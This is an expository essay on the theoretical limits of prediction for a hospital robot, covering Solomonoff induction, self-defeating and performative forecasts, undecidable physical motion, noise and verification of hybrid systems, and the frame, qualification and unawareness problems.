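By Lemma 3.3, no computable predictor can do this for every computable sequence, so Solomonoff's method cannot be computable. It fails to be computable because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never stall. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, also admitted programs that may stall, and an algorithm can list this larger set. By running more programs for longer, a computer can then approximate the probability of any record from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and while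 both approximations are still rising, their ratio may rise or fall. The ratio converges to the right forecast, but no general method can determine how close it is at any stage.

Sterkenburg argues that using such a method requires deciding when to stop approximating and issue a forecast. If a computable rule makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some simple sequence. If no computable rule makes it, a machine can't carry out the procedure.

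Even in theory, Solomonoff's method can miss an obvious pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a stream in which every second bit repeats the one before and the remaining bits follow no computable rule. A robot's observations may well be like this, with a few regularities among much that it can't explain. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the standard version of the method can fail to learn the repetition. A version that rescales the forecasts so that their probabilities add up to 1 does learn it.

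### How much work a hard sequence takes

Lemma 3.3 is a worst-case result, and Legg also shows that the worst cases take extremely long to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program eventually computes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n observations, it runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the observations so far. The sequence that defeats this predictor must take longer than that to compute, because the obvious way of generating it includes running the predictor.

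In the talk *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard concludes that the predictor can learn every sequence that anything in our universe could generate. He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed fewer than 10¹²⁰ operations, a number that 2ⁿ passes at about n = 400. The predictor is still useless in practice, because after only 100 observations the next forecast could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

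Legg suggests that a useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, does this for highly repetitive sequences, which a short set of rules can build by joining earlier pieces. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110 1001 and is built by repeatedly adding a copy of the sequence so far with its 0s and 1s swapped. If the smallest such set of rules has size m, Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times m·log n mistakes in n observations. It uses LZ77, a compression method found in zip files, and on very repetitive sequences its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of observations. The result shows that one can prove useful limits on a predictor's mistakes when the class of sequences is narrow enough, though raw sensor readings contain noise and seldom have such a short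 description.

### Agents that try to defeat a forecast

A person or another machine, unlike a corridor, might work out the robot's next forecast in order to make it wrong. Scriven (1965) argues in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that nobody can predict such an agent, even in principle.

Scriven's predictor tries to infer from a body of information which of several alternatives an agent will choose. The agent cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which alternative it gets. It knows the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before choosing. Suppose the information is correct and implies that the agent will turn left. The agent works this out and turns right, so the information implied something false, which correct information cannot do. Correct information therefore implies no forecast of the choice.

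Keeping the forecast secret would not help the predictor, because the agent reconstructs it anyway. The argument does not depend on human free will, since, as Scriven remarks, a computer can easily be programmed with the same motive. He concludes that a system can obey exact laws without being predictable. We could still explain the agent's choice afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the agent, whom they call the avoider, can finish their calculations. They see no reason to believe this. To forecast the avoider's choice, the predictor has to follow the avoider's calculation, which consists largely of following the predictor's calculation, so the amount of work each must do depends on how much the other does.

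Suppose, for example, that each side must trace every step of the other's calculation and then take one more. Each then needs more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. If only the predictor has enough time, it forecasts correctly, but if only the avoider does, the predictor has to guess. Scriven could reply that the avoider has no limit on its calculation, but then the predictor might have none either, and the two would calculate forever.

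Lewis and Richardson concede that for any predictor, there is some possible avoider it cannot predict, but they deny that any one avoider can defeat every possible predictor. Legg's results have the same form, since each computable predictor fails on some sequence and each computable sequence has a predictor that learns to predict it. Hibbard describes the contest between predictor and avoider as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. In his software experiments, a win gave a side more memory and a loss took some away. Over a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory.

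For a robot, the concession matters more than the rest of the dispute. A robot has a particular computer, and an opponent with a copy of its software could run it on a faster one. Often the opponent wouldn't need to calculate the robot's prediction, because the robot's movements reveal it. If a robot in a corridor swerves left, everyone there can see that it expects them to go right, and a visitor who wants to prove it wrong can step left.

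### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster can try to allow for how the audience will react to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts published the same year, showed that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true.

A screen in the hospital lobby could forecast the share p of visitors who will take the main lift in the next hour. Visitors dislike crowds, so the share who take the lift is r(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. If the screen shows 80%, only 40% take the lift, and if it shows 40%, then 60% do. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.53, or about 53%.

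The forecaster could find this number by announcing each hour the share observed in the hour before. If the first forecast is 80%, the next four are 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, and the error halves each time. This works because the visitors react mildly to the forecast. If each extra percentage point put off more than one visitor in a hundred, the forecasts would swing further and further from the answer.

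A self-consistent forecast exists whenever r is continuous (has no sudden jumps) and both the forecast and the outcome stay between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this result to several quantities at once. The theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. To calculate it, a forecaster must know r, including how far people will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

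Scriven objected that people's real reactions to a forecast can jump. Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote whenever the published forecast is 50% or lower, because supporters rally, and 45% whenever it is higher, because some of them relax. No forecast is correct in this case. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) proved that a correct public forecast can also fail to exist in models of otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

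Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the jumps by choosing the forecast at random. In the election example, the forecaster would announce a figure just below or just above 50%, about equally often. Each forecast is wrong by about five points, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel. On average, the forecasts therefore pass a test that can't distinguish between two nearly equal forecasts. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn such forecasts efficiently, without knowing in advance how people react. He also proves that the average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

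Such forecasts can be correct on average and still be uninformative. If a person always does whatever the method forecasts as less likely, it ends up forecasting about 50% every time, which would not help a robot choose a side of the corridor. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

Kusum describes a similar use of randomness in the theory of Solomonoff's predictor. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can settle. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve the predictor's problem, because a program generating the sequence could consult the same oracle and do the opposite of each forecast. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. Suppose a machine asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then does the opposite of what the answer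 implies. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow either answer at exactly 50%.

A predictor with such an oracle can match every forecaster that uses the same oracle, to within a fixed margin. But no algorithm can replace the oracle, because the predictor would then be computable and the argument against randomised predictors would apply to it again.

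### Inference devices

David Wolpert's theorems apply regardless of how a device reaches its answers, and they do not refer to programs. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert considers all possible histories of a universe. In each history, an inference device has a setup, such as the question someone has asked it, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity, such as the state of the sky at noon, if for each possible value there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "will the quantity have this value?" in every history where the device has that setup.

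No device can infer its own conclusion. If we ask it, "Will your answer be no?", then "yes" is wrong because its answer was not "no", and "no" is wrong because its answer was "no".

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. For example, suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

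These proofs hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. They do not involve time, so Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven does not apply to them. In an earlier paper, *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert compares the results to the halting theorem. Wolpert also concludes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

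The sense is indeed limited, because a device that cannot infer its own answer may still infer the position of every bed and trolley in the building. Two robots that meet in a corridor are in Bob and Alice's situation if one tries to block the other and each steers by its forecast of the other's turn. To succeed, the blocker must choose the same side as the other robot, which must choose a different side to get past. But if both always keep to the right, whatever they forecast, each can forecast the other's path correctly.

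## Proofs about predicting physical motion

A hospital robot mostly has to foresee movement, both its own and that of doors, beds and people. The laws of mechanics determine how an object moves from a given start, but in 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that knowing the laws and the start exactly is not always enough to predict where the object will go. He designed three-dimensional motions that imitate a Turing machine step by step, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the moving body will enter a certain region would also decide the halting problem.

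### A particle that computes

In mathematics, a billiard is a point particle that moves in straight lines and bounces off walls at the same angle it arrived. Moore suggested that three-dimensional billiards could compute, but argued that simpler systems might not be able to. Other designs for computing with billiards used many balls, three-dimensional walls or moving walls. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that a single particle on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine.

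The particle's position stores the tape. At certain checkpoints the particle crosses a line segment of length 1, and the crossing point is a number between 0 and 1. In base 3, this number has a 2 for each 1 on the tape and a 0 for each 0, with cells read alternately from the right and left halves of the tape. A tape whose only 1 is in the starting cell gives 2/3. Adding a 1 in the next cell to the right gives 20/27. Miranda and Ramos also record the head's position, by fitting a separate shrunken copy of this scale into the segment for each position the head can take.

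The table has one checkpoint for each internal state of the machine and one corridor for each transition between states. In the corridors, two sorts of wall do the computing:

- Pairs of parabolic walls with a common focus move the head. They narrow or widen a beam of parallel paths by a factor of three, much as the mirrors of a telescope would.
- A jagged wall reads and writes. Its facets slope one way where the symbol under the head is 0 and the other way where it is 1, which sends the particle left or right into different corridors. A slight change in a facet's angle shifts the path by exactly the amount that rewrites the symbol.

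If the machine halts, the particle hits a final wall at a right angle and retraces its path, so its motion repeats forever. If the machine never halts, the particle never reaches that wall and its path never repeats. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle will reach the region around the final wall or whether its path is periodic. This is true even of a single table built for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The starting points are exact fractions, so the forecaster has all the information.

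It is easy to get a similar result without any motion. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) describes an example by Keijo Ruohonen in which a particle stays at 2⁻ᵐ if a certain program halts after m steps on input n, and at 0 if it never halts. For a suitable program, no algorithm can decide for every n whether the particle is at 0, but only because the description of its position already contains the halting problem. Miranda and Ramos exclude such tricks by requiring an algorithm that outputs the exact coordinates of each starting point, and a path that reproduces every step of the computation.

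Their table still needs walls that nobody could build. When the head is ten cells to the right of its start, the jagged wall needs about two million facets, each about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ times as long as the checkpoint. If the checkpoint were a metre long, a facet would be smaller than a proton. The complete wall has infinitely many of these fine oscillations, and the particle must be a point that loses no energy and follows its path exactly.

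Miranda and Ramos argue that the result is still relevant to real mechanics, because billiards are the limit of systems in which a steep force replaces each hard wall. But a particle in such a system stays close to the billiard path only for a finite time, and the undecidable questions are about unlimited time. Miranda and Ramos also draw an analogy with near-collisions between planets. Their theorem shows that motion can be undecidable even when its laws are deterministic, but it doesn't identify a real object that moves this way.

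### Machines with a digital controller

Simpler models than the billiard have the same problem, including the hybrid automaton, the usual model of a robot. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "drive", "brake" and "wait". In each mode, equations determine how continuous quantities like speed, distance and battery charge change. Conditions on these quantities determine when the automaton may or must switch modes, and a switch can reset some of them. A hospital robot might drive at 1 m/s until an obstacle is 2 m away and then switch to "brake". The reachability question is whether the automaton ever enters a given set of states, such as those where the distance to the obstacle is zero and the robot is still moving.

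Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. But in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that reachability becomes undecidable if we add a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause.

According to Bournez and Campagnolo, most proofs of this kind are reductions from two-counter machines. Such a machine has two counters that hold whole numbers, and its program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed that these operations are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so whether a two-counter machine halts is also undecidable.

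The idea is easiest to follow in an automaton whose quantities change at constant rates. The automaton stores a counter's value n as a quantity x = 2⁻ⁿ, so 0 is stored as 1, 1 as 1/2 and 2 as 1/4. To add one to the counter, it must halve x. It sets a second quantity y to 0, then lets x fall at rate 1 while y rises at rate 1/2. When x reaches 0, y is half of what x was, and y now stores the counter's value. To subtract one, the automaton makes y rise at rate 2 instead. To test for zero, it checks whether the stored quantity is exactly 1. Each instruction of the counter machine becomes a few modes of the automaton, which enters a mode called "halted" exactly when the counter machine halts.

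In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra concludes from a reduction of this kind that safety cannot be verified automatically for rectangular hybrid automata, a class in which each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits. As with programs, this rules out a single method for the whole class, but a proof about a particular robot may still be possible.

A deadline does not always make the question decidable. In some of these models, the automaton can switch modes infinitely often in a finite time, like an ideal ball whose bounces get shorter and shorter until it comes to rest. Bournez and Campagnolo cite a construction by Eugene Asarin and Oded Maler that uses this switching to fit an endless computation into a finite time. A real controller can't switch infinitely often in a finite time, because it is limited to a certain number of switches per second.

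### Why chaos is a different problem

Forecasts of chaotic motion fail for another reason, which is that small errors grow roughly exponentially. Suppose errors grow as eᵗ, with t in seconds. An error of 1 mm in the starting position becomes 1 m after 6.9 seconds, when eᵗ = 1,000. If we measure the start a thousand times more precisely, to 1 micrometre, the error takes 13.8 seconds to reach 1 m. Each further 6.9 seconds requires another thousandfold improvement. To forecast the position to within 1 m after 69 seconds, we would have to know the start to within 10⁻³⁰ m, far less than the width of an atom.

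But chaos may hardly matter over short times. A robot that can stop within 1.5 seconds only has to forecast that far ahead, and in that time an error of 1 mm grows to about 4.5 mm.

Better measurement therefore helps a little against chaos, but it can't help with the undecidable questions about the billiard, because those questions already assume an exact starting point. Chaos also affects forecasts for a definite time, such as where the particle will be after a minute. If the starting point is exact, a computer can calculate that position to any precision, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether the particle will ever reach the region.

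One system can have both problems. Some of the billiard's parabolic walls triple any error in the particle's position, so a particle that starts slightly out of place soon carries out the wrong computation.

### How noise can restore decidability

The main reply to the undecidability results rests on this sensitivity. The billiard and the counter automaton both store an unlimited memory in a bounded range by using ever finer differences in position. The stored quantities for counter values 49 and 50, for example, differ by only 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Any real disturbance would wipe out such differences. Bournez and Campagnolo describe a "folklore conjecture" among verification researchers that realistic, noisy systems are therefore never undecidable.

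Martin Fränzle proved a version of this in 1999. If noise at each step can move the system up to a distance ε from where the exact rule would put it, the reachable states spread out in patches of at least a certain size. A bounded region has room for only finitely many separate patches. A floor 10 m square, for instance, can hold little more than a million points that are all at least 1 cm apart. A program that computes the reachable states step by step must therefore eventually stop finding new patches.

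Fränzle called a system robust if it is either unsafe, or safe even with some small amount of noise. For robust systems in a bounded region, an algorithm can decide safety by alternating between two searches. The first follows the exact motion to find a collision. The second computes the reachable states with a smaller and smaller noise level ε until no collision is reachable. If the system is robust, one of the searches will succeed.

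Both searches can run forever on a fragile system, which is one that is safe only if there is no noise. A robot that always stops just short of touching the wall, with no clearance to spare, would be fragile. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) argues that a fragile model isn't a reliable description of a real system, since real systems are always subject to noise. But it also points out that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton is robust. An engineer whose search has run for a week may not know whether the model is fragile or the search just needs more time.

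In 2001 Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani extended the result to several kinds of system, including Turing machines whose distant tape cells are unreliable. They considered the states that remain reachable however small the noise becomes. If a state is not reachable in this sense, an algorithm can eventually confirm it. This is more useful to a safety engineer than confirming that a state is reachable, because it gives a general method for confirming every system that is safe with a margin. In the noise-free case, a long enough run reveals any collision, but no general method can confirm every safe system. A robust system has the same reachable states with vanishing noise as without noise, so an algorithm can determine whether a given state is reachable.

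Another approach restricts the claims instead of adding noise to the model. If an object starts at 0 and moves at 1 m/s, the claim that it gets to 0.99 m within a second has a margin, but the claim that it gets to 1 m has none, because the object arrives only at the last instant. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that a proof search can decide claims with such a margin about motion that follows differential equations, provided that the safety claims have a time limit. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) shows that every true and robust claim that a hybrid system can reach some state has a proof, even when the system may run for any length of time. The main restriction is on how engineers write conditions. A controller can't check that a distance is exactly 2 m, which would take infinitely many decimal places, but it can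 check that the distance is between 1.9 m and 2.1 m.

### Systems that stay undecidable despite noise

The folklore conjecture is false if "robust" has a looser meaning. In 2000, Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin proved that the main verification questions remain undecidable for hybrid systems that, whenever they allow one path, also allow all paths close enough to it. The distance that counts as "close enough" can vary between paths, with no minimum that applies to all of them. Fränzle's argument needs a single noise level for the whole motion, because patches that can shrink without limit might never fill the room.

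Randomness doesn't guarantee decidability either. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) considers automata that wait a random time before each switch. Even with simple rates and switching conditions, no algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a given state for every such automaton.

Unlimited space also brings undecidability back. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu proved in 2007 that certain polynomial differential equations simulate Turing machines correctly even when small errors disturb them. They stored the tape as whole numbers instead of fractions. Neighbouring whole numbers are always 1 apart, so the system can correct a small error by something like rounding. But the numbers become enormous. If a tape of 100 binary cells were stored as a distance, with 1 mm between neighbouring values, the distance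 could be about 10²⁷ m, more than the diameter of the observable universe.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer encounter the same limit. In their logic, a loop that keeps adding 1 to a variable can go through every whole number, so a claim that the loop is always safe can express a statement about all of them. No semi-decision method exists for all such claims, so Abou El Wafa and Platzer exclude unbounded loops from the safety claims their theorem covers.

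A hospital robot moves in a bounded building, and its motors and sensors have errors that do not shrink to zero as it drives. Its physical motion is therefore much closer to Fränzle's conditions than to any of these exceptions. A model of the robot may still be fragile, for example if its designer left out those errors and allowed no clearance.

### What a decidable question can cost

We can know that an algorithm will finish without knowing when. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, work out how much computation is needed for systems that move in steps within a bounded region. Their method covers the region with small cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the motion, allowing for a small error, could lead there. If no path of arrows connects the start to the target, the target is unreachable, and the set of cells that can be reached from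 the start by following arrows is a certificate that others can check.

The amount of memory the method needs depends on how much noise can be added to the system without changing the answer. Let n be the number of digits it takes to write down the start and the target. If noise of size 2^(−p(n)), where p is a polynomial, leaves the answer unchanged, the method needs only polynomial space, meaning its memory use grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

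The method saves memory by never storing the whole network of arrows. To check whether a path of at most 1,024 arrows leads from one cell to another, it tries every cell as the midpoint. For each midpoint, it looks for a path of at most 512 arrows from the first cell to the midpoint, then reuses the same memory to look for a path of at most 512 arrows from the midpoint to the second cell. It splits these paths in the same way until only single arrows are left.

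This method takes little memory but may take a very long time. Six numbers can describe a robot's position and velocity on a floor and one person's position. If we divide the range of each number into 1,024 parts, we get 2⁶⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that handled a billion cells per second would need more than 36 years to visit each cell once, and the method visits many of them repeatedly.

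No general method is likely to avoid this. Blanc and Bournez also prove a converse, that a computer can translate any problem solvable in polynomial space into a reachability question about a system with this degree of robustness. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) proves similar results for computation with real numbers, including systems that move continuously. A fast method for all such systems would therefore give a fast method for every problem solvable in polynomial space, and all known general methods for the hardest of those problems take exponential time.

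These are also worst-case results, and many systems are far easier to predict. For example, Blanc and Bournez prove that polynomial time is enough if ignoring all paths above a polynomial length doesn't change the answer.

### Accepting a small error over a short horizon

Delta-complete analysis gives up exactness in borderline cases in return for an answer that always arrives. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, let the user choose a small number δ, a time limit for each mode and a maximum number of mode changes. Their method then gives one of two answers:

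- "Safe" means that the system, exactly as modelled, cannot reach an unsafe state within those limits.
- "δ-unsafe" means that it could reach one if every condition in the model were loosened by up to δ. A switch that should happen at a height of exactly 0, for example, could then happen at any height between −δ and δ.

If a system is safe by only a very small margin, both answers are true and the method may give either. Because it never has to settle borderline cases exactly, it can always finish. It may raise a false alarm about a system that is barely safe, but it never calls an unsafe model safe. A smaller δ reduces the false alarms but can lengthen the calculation. For models with differential equations, the problem is again as hard as any in polynomial space, and the worst-case running time is exponential.

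Gao and colleagues tested the method with a program called dReach on an ordinary desktop computer. With δ = 0.01, dReach took between 2.4 and 13.8 seconds to answer each of four questions about a detailed model of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, allowing at most three mode changes. A model of irregular heartbeat with 23 mode changes took 135 seconds, and one of cancer treatment with only two took about six minutes. On one system of three equations, dReach did not finish in a reasonable time, although another tool, Flow*, handled it efficiently.

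Engineers can accept running times like these when they check a design in advance, such as when they compute a robot's reachable states to certify it. A drone in flight can't wait 13.8 seconds to find out whether its next manoeuvre is safe, so it needs a rougher forecast, a shorter horizon or a result computed beforehand.

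## Philosophical arguments that no list of circumstances is complete

The proofs about physical motion start from a complete description of the system. A hospital robot's designers have to write that description, and they may leave out something that matters, such as a patient's oxygen tube trailing across the corridor floor. Arguments from AI research, law and economics suggest that designers cannot be sure they have included everything that matters.

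### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to choose its actions by proving, in formal logic, that they would achieve a goal. One of their examples is a phone call. To prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get through, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such facts don't follow from logic alone, so a programmer might have to state, for every action, each fact it leaves unchanged. With n actions and m changeable facts, that could take m × n statements, or 100,000 for a robot with 50 actions and 2,000 changeable facts. The need for all these statements is the frame problem in its original, narrow sense.

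Their first suggestion was to state only what each action changes and let the program presume that everything else stays the same. But actions also have indirect effects. If a robot carries a tray to a ward, the medicines on the tray move too, even if the description of the action mentions only the tray. Working out such effects is called the ramification problem. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proves that a method can derive them without a list by using an ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things in the robot's world and how they are related. The method also detects when an action's stated effects contradict the ontology. This part of the problem therefore has a formal solution, but it depends on an ontology that somebody has to provide. If the ontology leaves out tubes, the method will not deduce that the robot has pulled one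 loose.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy and Hayes also listed seven ways in which the phone call could fail. For example, the page with the number may be missing from the directory, the phone system may be out of order, or the person at the other end may suddenly fall ill. A programmer could add a condition to exclude each of these, but one can always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes called this difficulty "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

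McCarthy later called this the qualification problem. He illustrated it with the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. Someone who wants to reject the standard solution can object that the boat might leak, have no oars or be swallowed by a sea monster. Ruling out one objection does not prevent another.

This argument shows that people can keep inventing exceptions, but not that the exceptions are likely or that each needs its own condition. Unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, the argument is not a theorem.

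McCarthy and Hayes tentatively replied with an early form of default reasoning. Their program may conclude that the call will probably succeed if calls normally succeed and if success is consistent with everything else the program has accepted. The statement that the phone system is out of order would block this conclusion. They point out that no algorithm can check consistency in every case, so undecidability limits this method too. They suggest accepting only statements that a particular proof procedure can show to be consistent.

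Any useful robot has to act without first ruling out every exception, and default reasoning lets it do so. But default reasoning doesn't help with an exception the robot cannot recognise. A robot that assumes the floor is clear unless it detects an obstacle will still drive over the tube if its software doesn't classify tubes as obstacles.

### Dennett's robots

A robot can also fail when its description includes everything that matters. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. Each learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb.

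- R1 sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but does not work out that the bomb will come along. Its mistake is to consider only the effect it intends.
- R1D1 also deduces the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. It treats every consequence as equally worth working out.
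- R2D1 has a method for labelling consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. It has to examine each consequence in order to ignore it, so it saves no time.

Dennett uses "frame problem" for this wider difficulty of using the right knowledge in time. Perfect probabilities would not remove it. R1D1 might have in its memory that the bomb has a 0.997 chance of staying on the wagon, and still not retrieve it before the bomb explodes.

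Dennett offers no solution, but since people face the same problem, he does not conclude that intelligent robots are impossible. He suggests that people cope by combining rather sloppy planning with frequent checks on how things are going. Similarly, a hospital robot doesn't have to foresee every effect of a ten-minute trip if it checks its surroundings several times a second and can stop in time. Checking helps less with actions that nobody can undo, such as giving a patient the wrong medicine.

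### Hart on unforeseen cases

Lawmakers also write rules for situations they have not yet seen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. They did not think of a child bringing an electric toy car, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play.

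Rule-makers therefore have two handicaps. They do not know every combination of circumstances the future may bring, and as a result their aims are partly unsettled. Rules could settle everything beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all their combinations, but Hart says that our world is plainly not like this.

Hart concludes that the law should leave some questions open, so that officials can decide them once a real case shows what is at stake. A rule that allows no such choice settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), reads this as an argument mainly about good policy rather than the nature of language. On that reading, whether to leave room for judgment depends on the drawbacks in each field. Hart accepts that fixed rules work well where one consideration almost always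 outweighs the rest, as with the rule against killing.

Fixed rules can also cover circumstances that nobody listed. A robot that stops whenever anything comes within half a metre will stop for a bed, a child or an animal. But stopping can do harm, for instance if the robot is blocking a resuscitation team. Hart makes a similar point about drivers, who lose little by stopping to look and listen unless they are driving to hospital with someone who is bleeding to death.

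Hart's remedy is harder to apply to robots than to courts. A robot can stop and ask a human operator if there is time. Otherwise, its software has to decide, using a method its designers chose before the case arose.

### A theorem about unawareness

In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) illustrate unawareness with a person planning a house who fails to foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where they want it. The possibility of a ban has not occurred to this person, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

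Economists usually represent uncertainty with a set of states, each of which completely describes one way the world might be. An event, such as "there is a tube on the floor", is the set of all states in which it is true. Dekel and colleagues set three requirements for unawareness in such a model:

- An agent that is unaware of an event does not know that the event is true, and does not know that it doesn't know.
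- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either there is a tube or there isn't". Suppose a robot is unaware of the tube. Let N be the statement "the robot does not know that it is unaware of the tube". By the second requirement, N is true in every state, so the robot knows N. By the third requirement, the robot is unaware of its own unawareness, so by the first it does not know N. This is a contradiction, so a robot in such a model is never unaware of anything.

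Dropping the assumption that the robot knows whatever is true in every state does not help much. Suppose only that the robot knows everything that follows from what it knows. If it is unaware of even one event, the same argument shows that it does not know something that is true in every state. But whatever is true in every state follows from anything the robot could know, so the robot must know nothing.

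Dekel and colleagues attribute the contradiction to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. The contradiction disappears if the agent has separate, less detailed states in which some statements are neither true nor false. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) keeps the standard states and instead revises the assumption about what the agent always knows.

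The theorem therefore shows that an engineer who describes a robot's knowledge with a standard model has in effect assumed that the robot has thought of everything. It doesn't show that any particular list of states is incomplete, or that unawareness can't be described mathematically.

### Probabilities over a fixed list

The same assumption affects a robot that spreads its probabilities over a fixed list. Suppose the robot feels a slight tug on one wheel because it has caught the tube. Its software lists three explanations:

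| Explanation | Probability before the tug | Chance of such a tug if true | Probability after the tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven floor | 50% | 0.001 | 42% |
| Worn bearing | 30% | 0.002 | 50% |
| Soft tyre | 20% | 0.0005 | 8% |

The robot now assigns the highest probability to a worn bearing. It assigns none to the tube, and further readings can only move probability among the three listed explanations. Such a tug had a probability of only 0.0012 under the list as a whole, which was a warning sign, but the robot loses this information when it rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

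A catch-all explanation, "something else", would use it. Suppose we give the catch-all a starting probability of 5%, reduce the others in proportion, and assume that it produces each of 20 kinds of reading equally often. After the tug, its probability rises to 69%, which is a good reason to stop. Including a catch-all is compatible with the requirements of Dekel and colleagues, who allow an agent to know that it is unaware of something, as long as it does not know what.

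The catch-all's probabilities rest on little evidence. McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available, although operating records can give some idea of how often something new turns up. The robot also cannot decide what to do if it knows only that it has met "something else", since stopping may be right for a tube and wrong for a fire. The catch-all raises an alarm only if the reading looks odd, so it does not help when the tube gives the same readings as an empty floor.

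Solomonoff's predictor needs no catch-all hypothesis in any computable world because its list of hypotheses includes every program. However, no algorithm can compute its predictions exactly.

### Whether learned common sense helps

The replies so far still require designers to supply most of the robot's knowledge. A foundation model, which learns from a very broad collection of data, may reduce that work. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that much of this learning can happen before anyone defines the robot's task or surroundings.

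There is some evidence that such knowledge eases the qualification problem. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) used a language model to generate unstated conditions and intermediate steps for a conventional planning program. In simulation, the combined system produced more valid plans and completed more tasks than the planner alone.

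Other agents overlooked conditions that seem obvious. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many models that had to put "all the objects" away on a shelf tried to put a large television there too. A memory of failed actions helped them avoid repeating the attempt. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a software agent that had to delete a payment card from several apps. It deleted the card from one and assumed, without checking, that no other app had stored it.

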